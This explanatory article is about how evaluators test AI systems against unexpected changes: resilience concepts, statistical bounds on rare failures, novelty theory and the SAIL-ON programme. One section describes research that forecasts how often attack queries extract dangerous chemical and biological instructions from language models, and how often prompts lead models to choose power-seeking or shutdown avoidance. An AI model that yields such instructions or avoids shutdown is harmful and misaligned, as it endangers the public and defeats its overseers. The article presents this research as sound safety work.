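# Testing how AI systems handle the unexpected

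## What counts as a surprise, and what handling one well means

Testing how AI systems handle the unexpected is a branch of AI evaluation. Evaluators change something in a system's surroundings, tools or task, usually without warning, and record whether the system notices, keeps working, recovers, asks for help or stops safely. The systems include game-playing programs, driverless cars and agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, often through software tools, to reach a goal. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) pointed out that people mean to use AI in circumstances its designers cannot fully envision. Ordinary tests don't cover those circumstances, so a system can do very well on everything its designers thought of and still fail when something else happens.

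An invented example illustrates the basic terms. A warehouse robot carries pallets between shelves by following painted lines on the floor. One night, somebody removes the lines and paints new ones. When the robot leaves its charging bay in the morning, the floor no longer matches its map.

### Whose surprise

A surprise is an event or change that a system, its designers or its evaluators did not expect. The same change often surprises some of them but not others. The new lines surprise the robot if they conflict with its map or with the floors in its training data, but its designers may have expected warehouses to repaint and perhaps written a routine for it. If the robot steers by laser and ignores the floor, the new lines make no difference to it, though they might surprise designers who thought the old ones were permanent. An evaluator who laid the new lines herself would expect the change,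 even if the robot and its designers did not.

An evaluator has foreseen every surprise in a staged test, because she had to think of it, build it and decide what a good response would look like. She can still keep it secret from the system's designers. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Cohen, 2024) describes a proposal from Mayank Kejriwal, a researcher at the University of Southern California, and colleagues in which one team builds the system and a separate team writes the tests and keeps them secret, much as in a blind clinical trial. In the example behind the title, a driverless car encounters a chicken crossing a city street. The car might treat it like a squirrel and brake, or nothing in the car's training might resemble a walking bird. Secrecy helps prevent developers from tailoring a system to a test they know, which they sometimes do without realising it. The tests are still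 limited to what their writers can imagine, and what anyone can estimate about events nobody has listed is a question for theory.

It also matters what kind of change has happened. Experimenters use the word novelty for a change to the world that lies outside a system's training or design, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates four ways in which the world can drift from the training data. In the warehouse they might look like this:

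- Covariate shift: the lines are tape instead of paint, but they mean the same thing.
- Label shift: the markings are the old ones, but far more aisles than usual are closed.
- Concept drift: yellow used to mean "drive here" and now means "keep out".
- Adversarial shift: a thief lays tape that leads to the loading dock.

Concept drift is especially hard for a robot to detect. When the meaning of a yellow line changes, the line still looks the same, so nothing in the camera image is unusual and the robot drives into the wrong aisle with high confidence.

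### Performance, capability, robustness and resilience

Performance is how well a system does its task under given conditions. Capability is the best it can do, whether or not it does so reliably. Robustness means maintaining performance as conditions change, and resilience means recovering performance after a disturbance has lowered it. An example of three robots, with invented figures in pallets per hour, shows how these differ.

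| Robot | Ordinary floor | First hour on the new lines | By midday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 19 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Robot A is robust, but we don't know whether it is resilient, because nothing has yet made it fail. Robot B is resilient but not robust, since it fails for a morning, then redraws its map and recovers. Robot C performs well on the ordinary floor but is neither robust nor resilient, though it may be more capable than its zeros suggest. If its engineers switched on a different steering mode in the laboratory and it crossed a bare floor without trouble, that would show it could do the job all along but failed to do it when needed. An evaluator who looked only at the first column would call the three robots equal.

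Real evaluations can hide differences in the same way. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compared ten methods of controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks. Two of them, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed almost the same share, 56.3% and 55.8%. But one needed 4.8 times as much recovery effort as the other, meaning roughly the extra planning, movement and risk between going off course and getting back. This is one simulator and one way of counting effort, but it shows that a success rate can be a poor guide to resilience.

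Researchers use the word "resilience" to mean different things. Woods (2015) sorted the uses into four: rebound after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when surprise challenges a system's limits, and the ability to keep adapting over the long run. Robot B is resilient in the first sense and robot A in the second, so two evaluators using different definitions could rank them in opposite orders and both be right.

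### Rare events and broken models

Some surprises are merely rare, while others show that people's understanding of the world was wrong. Zvi Lanir drew this distinction after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack nearly overwhelmed Israeli forces, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Resilience Corner*. The usual illustration is a lottery. Buying a ticket and losing is a normal event. Buying a ticket and winning is a situational surprise, because it is unlikely but the buyer knew it could happen. Winning without having bought a ticket is a fundamental surprise.

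Wears and Webb's *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* lists four differences Lanir gave between situational and fundamental surprises. A situational surprise fits people's basic beliefs about how things work, whereas a fundamental one refutes them. Nobody can say in advance what to watch for with a fundamental surprise. Advance information can avert a situational surprise, but with a fundamental one the information is itself the surprise. For example, someone without a lottery ticket who is told they will win tomorrow is astonished today. People also find it hard to learn from fundamental surprises.

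Repainted lines in the warehouse are a situational surprise to designers who know that warehouses repaint. But suppose the designers assumed that every line on the floor marks a route for their robots, and overnight a second company moves in and adds lines for its forklifts. Practice on a thousand repainted floors would not help, because the robot would accurately follow the new lines into forklift traffic.

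Wears and Webb studied a hospital that experienced both kinds of surprise in one incident. Shortly before midnight on a Monday, a network component failed and took down nearly all the computing at a large urban medical centre for 67 hours. At first this was a situational surprise, since the hospital had lost its whole system once before, 13 years earlier. But replacing the part did not bring the system back, because modules left over from an abandoned project, which nobody knew were there, blocked the restart. The same project had also changed the permissions on the start-up files, so no one in the IT department could correct them. The department had been wrong to believe that it understood its own system. It took roughly 36 hours to understand the failure fully, and by then people had accepted the explanation that a part had broken. The hospital's review produced 104 lessons, mostly local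 and technical, and the deeper lesson about how badly the department had misunderstood its system hardly spread beyond IT. Evaluators can make the same mistake by blaming a failed test on one routine when the fault lies in an assumption everybody shared.

Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019) argued in *Rethinking Resilience Analytics* that machines cannot cope with fundamental surprise. They reasoned that a model can adjust to unexpected data that still fit its structure, but that only the person who built it can change the structure, even with the most advanced AI. The argument suited models that engineers fitted to past data and then left to run. It applies much less to an agent that can write new code halfway through a task or ask someone to explain something unfamiliar. Tests are needed to establish how well such agents cope.

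The more durable part of the argument is that handling a surprise well depends on whether people are present and have time to respond. In October 2017 Hurricane Ophelia headed for Ireland, and the US wind forecast map ended in a sharp corner because its makers had never expected to map a tropical storm that far north and east. They were at work and the storm was slow, so they could publish a corrected map 12 hours later, but high-speed share trading doesn't leave people time to step in like this.

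Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, put the idea of a mistaken model into a formula. Take the plan that would be best in the real world, π\*, and the plan that looks best according to somebody's model of it, π†. Value both in the real world, and the gap is

Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†).

If the best route over the changed floor moves 19 pallets an hour and the route that looks best on the old map moves 4, the gap is 15 pallets an hour. Jin and Lee call a large gap a "black swan". Strictly, the gap measures exposure to a surprise, since it exists before anyone has run into it. A surprise is also always relative to someone's model, because a different model gives a different π†, and so a different gap.

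### Graceful extensibility

Every system can handle a limited range of conditions, and sooner or later something pushes it to the edge of that range. A brittle system collapses quickly once events carry it past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, the systems engineer David Woods (2018) calls the opposite graceful extensibility. A system with this quality draws on new resources and changes its methods and priorities so that it keeps meeting its most important goals. One of Woods's examples is an emergency room that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty accident.

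Woods proposes measuring saturation, meaning how much of a system's room for manoeuvre current events have already used up. Say the warehouse has forty robots and two supervisors, who normally take a call or two an hour. On the morning of the new lines, all forty robots call at once. The supervisors barely cope, though by lunchtime the number of deliveries looks respectable. But for those hours neither supervisor had any attention to spare, and a fallen shelf would have brought the warehouse to a halt, which the delivery count would not have shown.

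Woods lists three ways in which the stretching breaks down, and all three could happen in the warehouse. Problems may pile up faster than the supervisors can respond. Each robot may reroute around a blocked aisle and jam the next one, so that good local decisions add up to a bad result. Or the managers may keep trusting the old map after a morning of evidence against it.

Most of Woods's evidence comes from organisations such as hospitals, where people supply the stretch, often without anyone noticing. A robot that fails alone may do fine with an alert supervisor nearby, so an evaluator has to decide whether to test the robot or the whole warehouse. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a more modest version that needs no supervisor. The system estimates how close it is to the limits of its competence and steps down in stages, from a full deep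 model to a smaller one, then to a simpler model that people can interpret, and finally to fixed rules. This is closer to an orderly retreat than to stretching, and it works only if the system detects that it is near its limits before it starts making errors.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an AI system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected harmful events, or unforeseen changes in its surroundings or in how people use it. A system also qualifies if it can maintain its functions and structure through internal and external change, and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The text later describes resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". Robot A meets the part about withstanding and robot B the part about returning. The definition doesn't specify to whom the event must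 be unexpected, or how quickly the system must recover. The definition may soon change, because in December 2026 NIST published a draft successor to the framework that contains it and asked for public comment (NIST, 2026).

### The range of good responses

Before it can respond well, a system has to register that something has happened. Kejriwal and colleagues grade systems by how far they get: a weak one detects the unexpected event, a stronger one can also characterise it, and the strongest adapts to it in real time. Adapting is only one of several things worth doing, though. On the morning of the new lines, the robot could reasonably do any of these:

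- carry on, if the lines make no difference to its route;
- adapt, by steering from the shelves and redrawing its map;
- ask a supervisor what the lines mean;
- stop safely, which means somewhere other than in front of the fire exit;
- report honestly what it did and what it is unsure of.

Honest reporting should accompany every other item on the list. NIST notes that people may need to intervene when an AI system cannot detect or correct its own errors. They are unlikely to know they should if a robot leaves forty pallets in the wrong aisle and logs them as delivered.

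The choice among the remaining options depends on how much would be lost by stopping and how much by an error. If p is the chance that carrying on leads to an error, L the loss from that error and S the loss from stopping, stopping is better whenever p × L is greater than S. Suppose a twenty-minute halt costs 50 dollars and a collision with a shelf costs 5,000. The robot should stop if the chance of a collision is above one in a hundred. If it might hit a person instead of a shelf, it should stop at almost any doubt. If it is carrying blood for an operating theatre, the loss from stopping rises too. Asking for help often causes little loss, but not when forty robots ask at once.

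This calculation is unreliable in a fundamental surprise, because the robot gets p from its own model of the warehouse, and that model is wrong. A robot following the forklifts' lines would estimate a very small risk.

Stopping can also do harm. Eisenberg and colleagues describe the blackout of September 2011, when the loss of a single power line in Arizona set off protective equipment across the region. Each device switched off safely, as designed, before operators could react, and within 11 minutes 2.7 million customers had no electricity. Investigators concluded that operators could have run the grid so that it withstood the loss of that line. In stock markets, by contrast, shutting the exchange is sometimes the only reasonable response when trading programs drive prices down faster than anyone can repair the programs.

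The hospital could not stop, so it cut back some work and found other ways to do the rest. Staff cancelled elective operations and sent at least 70 ambulance cases elsewhere. They tracked patients with identity numbers reserved for mass-casualty events, and finance staff, who had no bills to send, carried orders and results by hand. As far as is known, no patient was injured. A test that accepted only one correct answer would have counted some of these responses as failures.

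### Developmental systems and the shelf life of a test

"Developmental" has two meanings in AI. It ordinarily describes a system that is still being built, whose engineers retrain it, patch it and swap its tools from week to week. It can also describe a system that keeps learning from experience, and so changes itself as well as being changed by people. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) uses the term in this second sense, for machines that start with a few innate abilities and learn the rest, as children do, by interacting with the world and the people in it. When the paper was written, the working examples had not progressed beyond the abilities of a child too young to walk.

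Test results for the unfinished system go out of date because the engineers act on them. Robot C fails on the new lines, they patch it, and next week it passes. The pass shows that the robot can now handle those lines, but they no longer count as a surprise. Last month's ramp result predates the patch, so it may no longer hold. Stefik and Price compare this way of working to whack-a-mole, since nobody knows what side effects a patch will have or which problem will appear next.

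A system that keeps learning also learns from the test, so its score on a second run partly measures memory. The evaluator can avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but the result soon goes out of date as the live system changes. More experience doesn't always help a system either. Jin and Lee warn that systems without fresh challenges can lose their ability to handle unforeseen conditions, and that optimising hard for a narrow task makes them brittle outside it. They propose continuing to stress-test systems after release, within safe limits, so that each shock leaves the system stronger, a property they call antifragility. Theirs is a position paper, and they concede that existing examples show only parts of what they want. The case against relying on a single test before release is stronger, because the world changes even when the system does not. Since both can change, a test result is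 of little use unless it records the date and the system's version number.

The evidence on these questions comes from very different sources. Theorists work out what anyone can infer about events that have never happened. Experimenters change the rules of games and simulated worlds without warning, or break tools that an agent depends on, so they know exactly what went wrong and when. Engineers use simulation to search huge numbers of situations for the ones that cause failure. Researchers also compare a system's stated confidence with its results, to see whether it signals when it can't handle a situation, and they check whether a staged event still surprises a system that may recognise a test. Records from public use contain events that nobody staged, usually with much less detail about the cause. Official test rules set out what regulators require developers to show.

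## Theory: what can be known about events nobody has listed

Suppose the warehouse's evaluators try to list everything that could go wrong on its floor. After a month they have 4,000 entries, including faded lines, new lines, spilled oil, a fallen pallet and a lost child. Then the second company arrives with its forklifts, which are not on the list. The evaluators can add forklifts, but they cannot tell how many other things are still missing.

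A program that invents surprises doesn't solve the problem. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* that any such generator must be incomplete. Its parts and the rules for combining them fix in advance everything it can produce, so its output forms a closed world, however large. For example, a program might combine six kinds of marking, ten colours and twenty obstacles to produce 1,200 floors that no robot has crossed, but it will never produce a flooded floor if water isn't one of its parts. The argument is about definitions. It means that nobody can finish the list of possible surprises, but it doesn't establish that the missing events are common or serious.

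Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often something will go wrong without knowing what it will be. Their simplest method needs only a record with no failures.

### What a clean record is worth

A robot works 300 shifts without a serious failure. Nobody can conclude that its failure rate is zero, but a high rate would make such a record unlikely. If the robot fails on a fraction p of its shifts, and the shifts are independent, the chance of 300 clean ones is (1 − p)^300. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%. So 1% is the 95% upper bound: with any higher failure rate, a run this good would happen less than one time in twenty. For n clean trials the bound is

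−ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n,

which is why statisticians call it the rule of three.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of operations with no deaths. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can only rule out death rates above 5%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

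Very low failure rates take an enormous amount of testing to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much testing driverless cars would need in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with a good chance of showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse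 on injuries.

When Kalra and Paddock made these calculations, Google had test-driven its 55 driverless cars for about 1.3 million miles. Commercial fleets are now far larger and cover the distance much sooner, but the public shares the road with them while the fleets gather this evidence.

Aircraft software has to meet much tighter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers watching a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

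Butler and Finelli also checked a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and project it down to the target. In one program the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, engineers would still have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Rarer bugs take longer to find, so the failure rate falls more slowly over time even if it falls steadily with each fix. Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing might be enough, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

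Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered evidence from redundant designs and good engineering practice as well as from testing. Combining the evidence supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of what some real systems required, often by several orders of magnitude. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that this still held. Cheaper computing had made very extensive simulated testing possible, but a tester with a billion clean simulated runs has to ask whether the simulator is faithful, and whether the program that marks each run right or wrong makes mistakes of its own. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading, that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could prove anything. They had proposed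 no such number, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence somebody can feasibly collect.

Few AI systems have to meet aviation limits. A developer who would accept one serious failure in 10,000 office tasks needs 30,000 tasks without a serious failure, which is feasible when each takes minutes on a computer. Making the tasks independent is harder. If the evaluators build all 30,000 from 50 templates, and tasks from the same template succeed or fail together, they have only 50 independent trials and can only bound the failure rate at 6%.

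### Counting the kinds seen once

A log that sorts events by kind holds more information than a simple count of failures. Alan Turing found a way to use it during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. On the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen is roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen).

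Suppose the warehouse has logged 10,000 disruptions, and 40 kinds of disruption appear in the log exactly once. The estimated chance that the next disruption is a new kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If we treat any logged event as the last to arrive, it was new at that moment only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 events. At 50 disruptions a day, a new kind should therefore appear about every five days.

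The estimate depends on how people sort the log. If a clerk files tape, chalk and forklift lines together under "floor markings", some of the 40 single cases disappear and the estimate falls, even though the warehouse itself hasn't changed. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the new kinds of events will be.

Ecologists have long used such estimates to work out the chance that the next insect they catch will belong to a new species. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies them to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it fail. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each distinct behaviour, such as reaching a new branch of the code, as a species. After a week with no failures, a tester can estimate the chance that the next input will make the program do something new. If every undiscovered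 bug would show up as new behaviour, the chance that the next input will trigger one can't be higher than that.

Many fuzzers, though, learn during testing and concentrate on inputs similar to those that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these tools. Learning changes a tool's odds of finding a given bug, so early inputs aren't representative of later ones. Evaluators who steer their tests toward recent failures should expect the same bias.

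Developers of driverless cars often drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, who works on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this method may never make a car safe enough if surprises come in an enormous number of kinds, each of them very rare.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise that exist | 10 | 100,000 |
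| How often each kind occurs | once in 100,000 hours | once in a billion hours |
| Surprises in the first million hours | about 100 | about 100 |
| Kinds met in that time | all 10 | about 100 |
| Share of surprises left after fixing those kinds | almost none | 99.9% |

After a million hours, the two fleets have had the same number of surprises and their engineers have worked equally hard, but fleet A has nearly finished finding new kinds of surprise and fleet B has barely started. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind from the share of surprises whose kind has appeared only once. Hardly any kind appears only once in fleet A's log, so its estimate is close to zero. Fleet B's estimate is close to 100% because nearly every kind in its log has appeared only once.

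Koopman concluded that cars will need to cope with novelty and detect when they are facing it. The table assumes, though, that each fix covers one kind of surprise. If teaching a car to give way to anything it doesn't recognise deals with 20,000 kinds at once, fleet B's prospects are much better. Nobody can settle by argument how heavy the real tail is, and the answer will differ between a motorway and a city centre.

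### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so evaluators can repeat a query many times, or use the model's internal probabilities, to work out how likely a particular answer is, which they can't do for events on roads or in warehouses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast behaviour that never appeared in testing. Evaluators typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models handle billions a day. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will almost certainly look safe if the evaluator tries it only once.

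Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they measure the worst query in 100, then the worst in 1,000, and extend the trend. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 gets the model to explain how to make a poison with probability 10^−3, and the worst in 1,000 does so with probability 10^−2. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −3 to −2, and the method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then succeed with probability 10^−1.33, or about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 with probability 10^−0.89, or about 13%.

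The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and the far ends of distributions. Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

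log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

One set of experiments tested models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations with 100,000 generated queries designed to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The experiments used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very wide. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the data instead of the extreme end, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated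 the probability 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

A behaviour can also become likely overall even when no single query is likely to produce it. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

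Jones and colleagues also tested ordinary use, with no attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job, and measured how often each led the model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on the questions developers most need to forecast, those where no prompt in the test set had made the bad option the likelier choice. The questions were multiple-choice and written by a model, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may behave differently in more open-ended situations.

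The forecasts reached at most a thousand times beyond the test set, well short of the gap between a typical evaluation and billions of daily queries. Even with more data, somebody would still have to name a behaviour before anyone could measure its probability. A developer can use the method to learn that a listed failure is likely to appear after release, but not to find a failure that nobody has thought of. The Good-Turing estimate does give the rate of unlisted kinds, but it doesn't identify them.

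### When the future stops resembling the sample

The rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate and the extreme-value forecast all assume that future events will come from the same source as the sample, and at the same rates. Jones and colleagues state that the test queries and later queries in their experiments come from one distribution. Real attackers, however, change their queries once they learn what works. Likewise, 300 clean shifts on the warehouse's own lines are no evidence about the shifts after the forklifts arrive.

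The assumption fails completely in a fundamental surprise, where events show that the model of the world is wrong. Eisenberg and colleagues argue that a model may then be useless or actively harmful. Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to detect influenza outbreaks from search queries, improved on existing methods at first but later became useless, and Google ended it as a separate service in 2015. A model does harm when people keep trusting it because each new batch of data seems to confirm its builders' original misconception.

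The near-collapse at California's Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States, came from that kind of misplaced trust. Its emergency spillway, which sent water down a bare hillside, had not failed in almost fifty years, but only because nobody had used it. The dam had also survived earlier floods, and the most recent risk analysis, from 2014, had left out flaws in the original design, poor maintenance and bad ground. In February 2017, storms filled the reservoir and the main spillway cracked. Experts disagreed about which spillway was safer. Operators kept using the main one at a reduced flow, and the reservoir rose until water poured over the emergency spillway. Within minutes, geologists saw erosion that threatened to bring down the hillside, and the crisis led to the largest evacuation order in the state's history. The remaining operators stopped trusting the emergency spillway and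 opened the main gates further than anyone ever had. This damaged the main spillway more but lowered the water in time.

A statistician could fairly object that the rule of three would not have misled anyone here. The emergency spillway had been through zero trials, so the data could not rule out any failure rate, even 100%. The mistake was to treat the record of the whole dam as the record of one untested part. No formula can decide which record applies, and to judge that here, the operators needed to know something about hillsides.

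Sometimes using a model changes what happens next. Before the stock market crash of 1987, investors protected themselves against a fall with "portfolio insurance", in which computers sold automatically as prices dropped. When prices did drop, the selling pushed them lower and set off more selling, and the main American share index lost about 20% in a day. Data from before the insurance became popular no longer described how the market behaved.

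The figures are still useful. A bound of 1% holds as long as conditions stay the same, and evaluators can watch for signs that they have changed. If the warehouse's recent log suddenly contains many kinds of disruption seen only once, the old sample is probably out of date. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use for a similar reason, since live queries are less likely to be out of date than test queries.

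### Novel to whom, and by what measure

Watching for change requires a definition of change. Boult and colleagues supply one that doesn't depend on listing or generating novelties. They compare it to defining a circle by an equation. The equation x² + y² = 1 lets anyone check whether a given point is on the circle, even if they have no procedure for drawing it. In the same way, a theory of novelty should let someone check whether a given situation is new. In slightly simplified notation, a state of the world w is novel for an agent if

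min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w′ in E.

E is every state of the world the agent has encountered so far, whether or not it remembers them. D measures how different two states are for the purposes of the task, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as "the same". A situation is novel if it differs by more than δ from every state in E. Novelty, like surprise, therefore depends on the agent, and it also depends on the choice of D. If D ignores colour, changing the lines from white to yellow isn't novel to a robot that has encountered the white ones.

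An agent knows the world only through its sensors, so Boult and colleagues apply the test separately to the world and to what the sensors pick up. They then ask whether the agent itself registers anything as new. The results can disagree:

- Imperceptible novelty: a new floor wax doubles the robot's braking distance, but the camera shows the same floor as yesterday.
- Faux novelty: a scratched lens makes a familiar floor look strange.
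- Ignored novelty: the new lines are plain in the camera image, and the robot treats them as the old ones.
- Unanimous novelty: the floor has changed, the image shows it and the robot flags it.

It is unfair to mark a robot down for failing to react directly to the wax, since nothing it can sense has changed. The lower score would reflect the limits of its camera.

Boult and colleagues measure whether a novelty matters by regret, the extra loss from the agent's action compared with the best one available. They tried this on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Their agent looked one step ahead, using fixed assumptions about gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of its own pushes. To their surprise, reasonable changes to the actual values made no difference to how well it balanced the pole, even though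 its simulations then used the wrong physics. Performance did drop when a steady sideways force acted on the cart, and it dropped more the further that force was from what the agent assumed.

A change can be new without being difficult, and an evaluator who tests only with harmless changes will credit systems with adapting when they didn't need to. As the CartPole example suggests, an evaluator can easily check a change beforehand by running it on a good agent that cannot adapt. If that agent does as well as it did without the change, the change does not test adaptation.

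The weakness of the theory is that somebody has to choose D, δ and the variables that describe the world. Boult and colleagues themselves advise caution about deciding in advance what matters to a task. In the warehouse, suppose the designers' variables include the position, colour and width of every line but not whose vehicles the line is for. A forklift line can then match an ordinary robot line on every variable, with a difference of zero, and the theory classes it as familiar. An incomplete set of variables thus causes the same problem as an incomplete list of events. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) adds that the framework does not assess a domain's complexity, which affects how hard it is to detect, characterise and adjust to a novelty. The theory provides no common scale for comparing, for example, how a system copes with a new force in CartPole and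 how one copes with a new kind of vehicle in a city.

### Testing skills and limiting damage

Evaluators can prepare for an event without naming it. A hospital that practises working without computers will be better off whatever takes the network down. Similarly, an evaluator can test whether a robot notices when its map doesn't match the floor, slows down when that happens, and asks before entering an aisle it can't interpret. These skills should help the robot handle a forklift even if no test included one.

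Evidence for a general skill comes from testing a system on many unrelated surprises, each used once. If a robot handles 300 of them without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, at 95% confidence, on its failure rate for the sort of surprises this evaluator invents. Real surprises may be of a different sort, so the evaluator still has to assume that the results carry over to them. That assumption is easier to accept here because it only requires the same skills to work on unfamiliar events, and experiments can check whether they do.

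*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead proposes predicting which tasks a general-purpose system will do well and rejecting the rest, because verifying that every task will go well is no longer feasible. In its example, six driverless cars all score 62.5% on average. One has trouble only on winding roads and another only in fog, so their owners know when not to use them. Others fail in no simple pattern, which makes them worse cars even though their score is the same. These predictions are still based on past trips, so they will be least reliable on a road that is strange in some way nobody recorded.

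Evaluators can also check how much damage a system could do at worst. Even when a surprise makes the chance of an error unknowable, engineers can limit the loss. A warehouse robot that can't exceed walking pace will hit things more gently whether it is following a forklift line or sliding on wax. An agent with a $100 spending limit can't spend more than that, however badly it misreads the situation. Eisenberg and colleagues describe designs that absorb damage in ways people have agreed on beforehand, and regard them as a fallback for automated systems when the usual overrides fail and nobody is there to improvise.

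Limits also rest on assumptions. The 100-dollar cap applies only to money, so it doesn't stop the agent from deleting a customer database. And if a million copies of the agent share a fault, they can lose 100 million dollars in an afternoon without any copy exceeding its cap.

That is also a reason to limit the number of copies, at least at first. A company that starts with ten robots will still be surprised by the forklifts, but ten robots will end up in the wrong aisle instead of ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini suggested accepting less stringent requirements early in some systems' lives, and treating this openly as a social decision about acceptable risk. Kalra and Paddock proposed pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability.

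## Experiments that change the world without warning

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a large programme to test how AI systems cope when their world changes without warning. It was called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON. By then AI systems could beat the best human players at chess and Go, whose rules never change. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, they were much worse at adapting to the conditions troops face, such as surprise enemy actions, shifting weather and unfamiliar ground.

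The programme ran until 2023. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to test them, and a firewall between the two groups kept the changes secret from the designers. In earlier research the same people had often done both jobs. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tune a system to one game. The domains included the video games Angry Birds, Minecraft and ViZDoom (a first-person shooter), the board game Monopoly, the pole-balancing task CartPole, and the recognition of images and human activities.

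The designers knew that a change was coming, but not which one. Several of the agent teams had also helped to write the programme's list of possible types of change, according to the acknowledgements in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023). The changes were therefore situational surprises for the designers, in Lanir's sense. A good result meant that an agent had coped with an unknown example of a known type.

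### Eight types of change

The list has eight types, and Holder and colleagues illustrate each with a change to chess.

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act for themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Things that do act | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
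| Relations | Fixed relations between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | What happens when things affect each other | Capturing a piece also costs you one of your own |
| Environment | Conditions that apply everywhere | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
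| Events | Chains of changes that no agent chose | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Chadwick and colleagues note that the later types are more complex in one sense but not necessarily harder to detect or adapt to, and that some changes fit more than one type. A chess program may do no worse when its opponent thinks for longer, but if it loses a piece every time it makes a capture, most of what it has learned about exchanging pieces is wrong.

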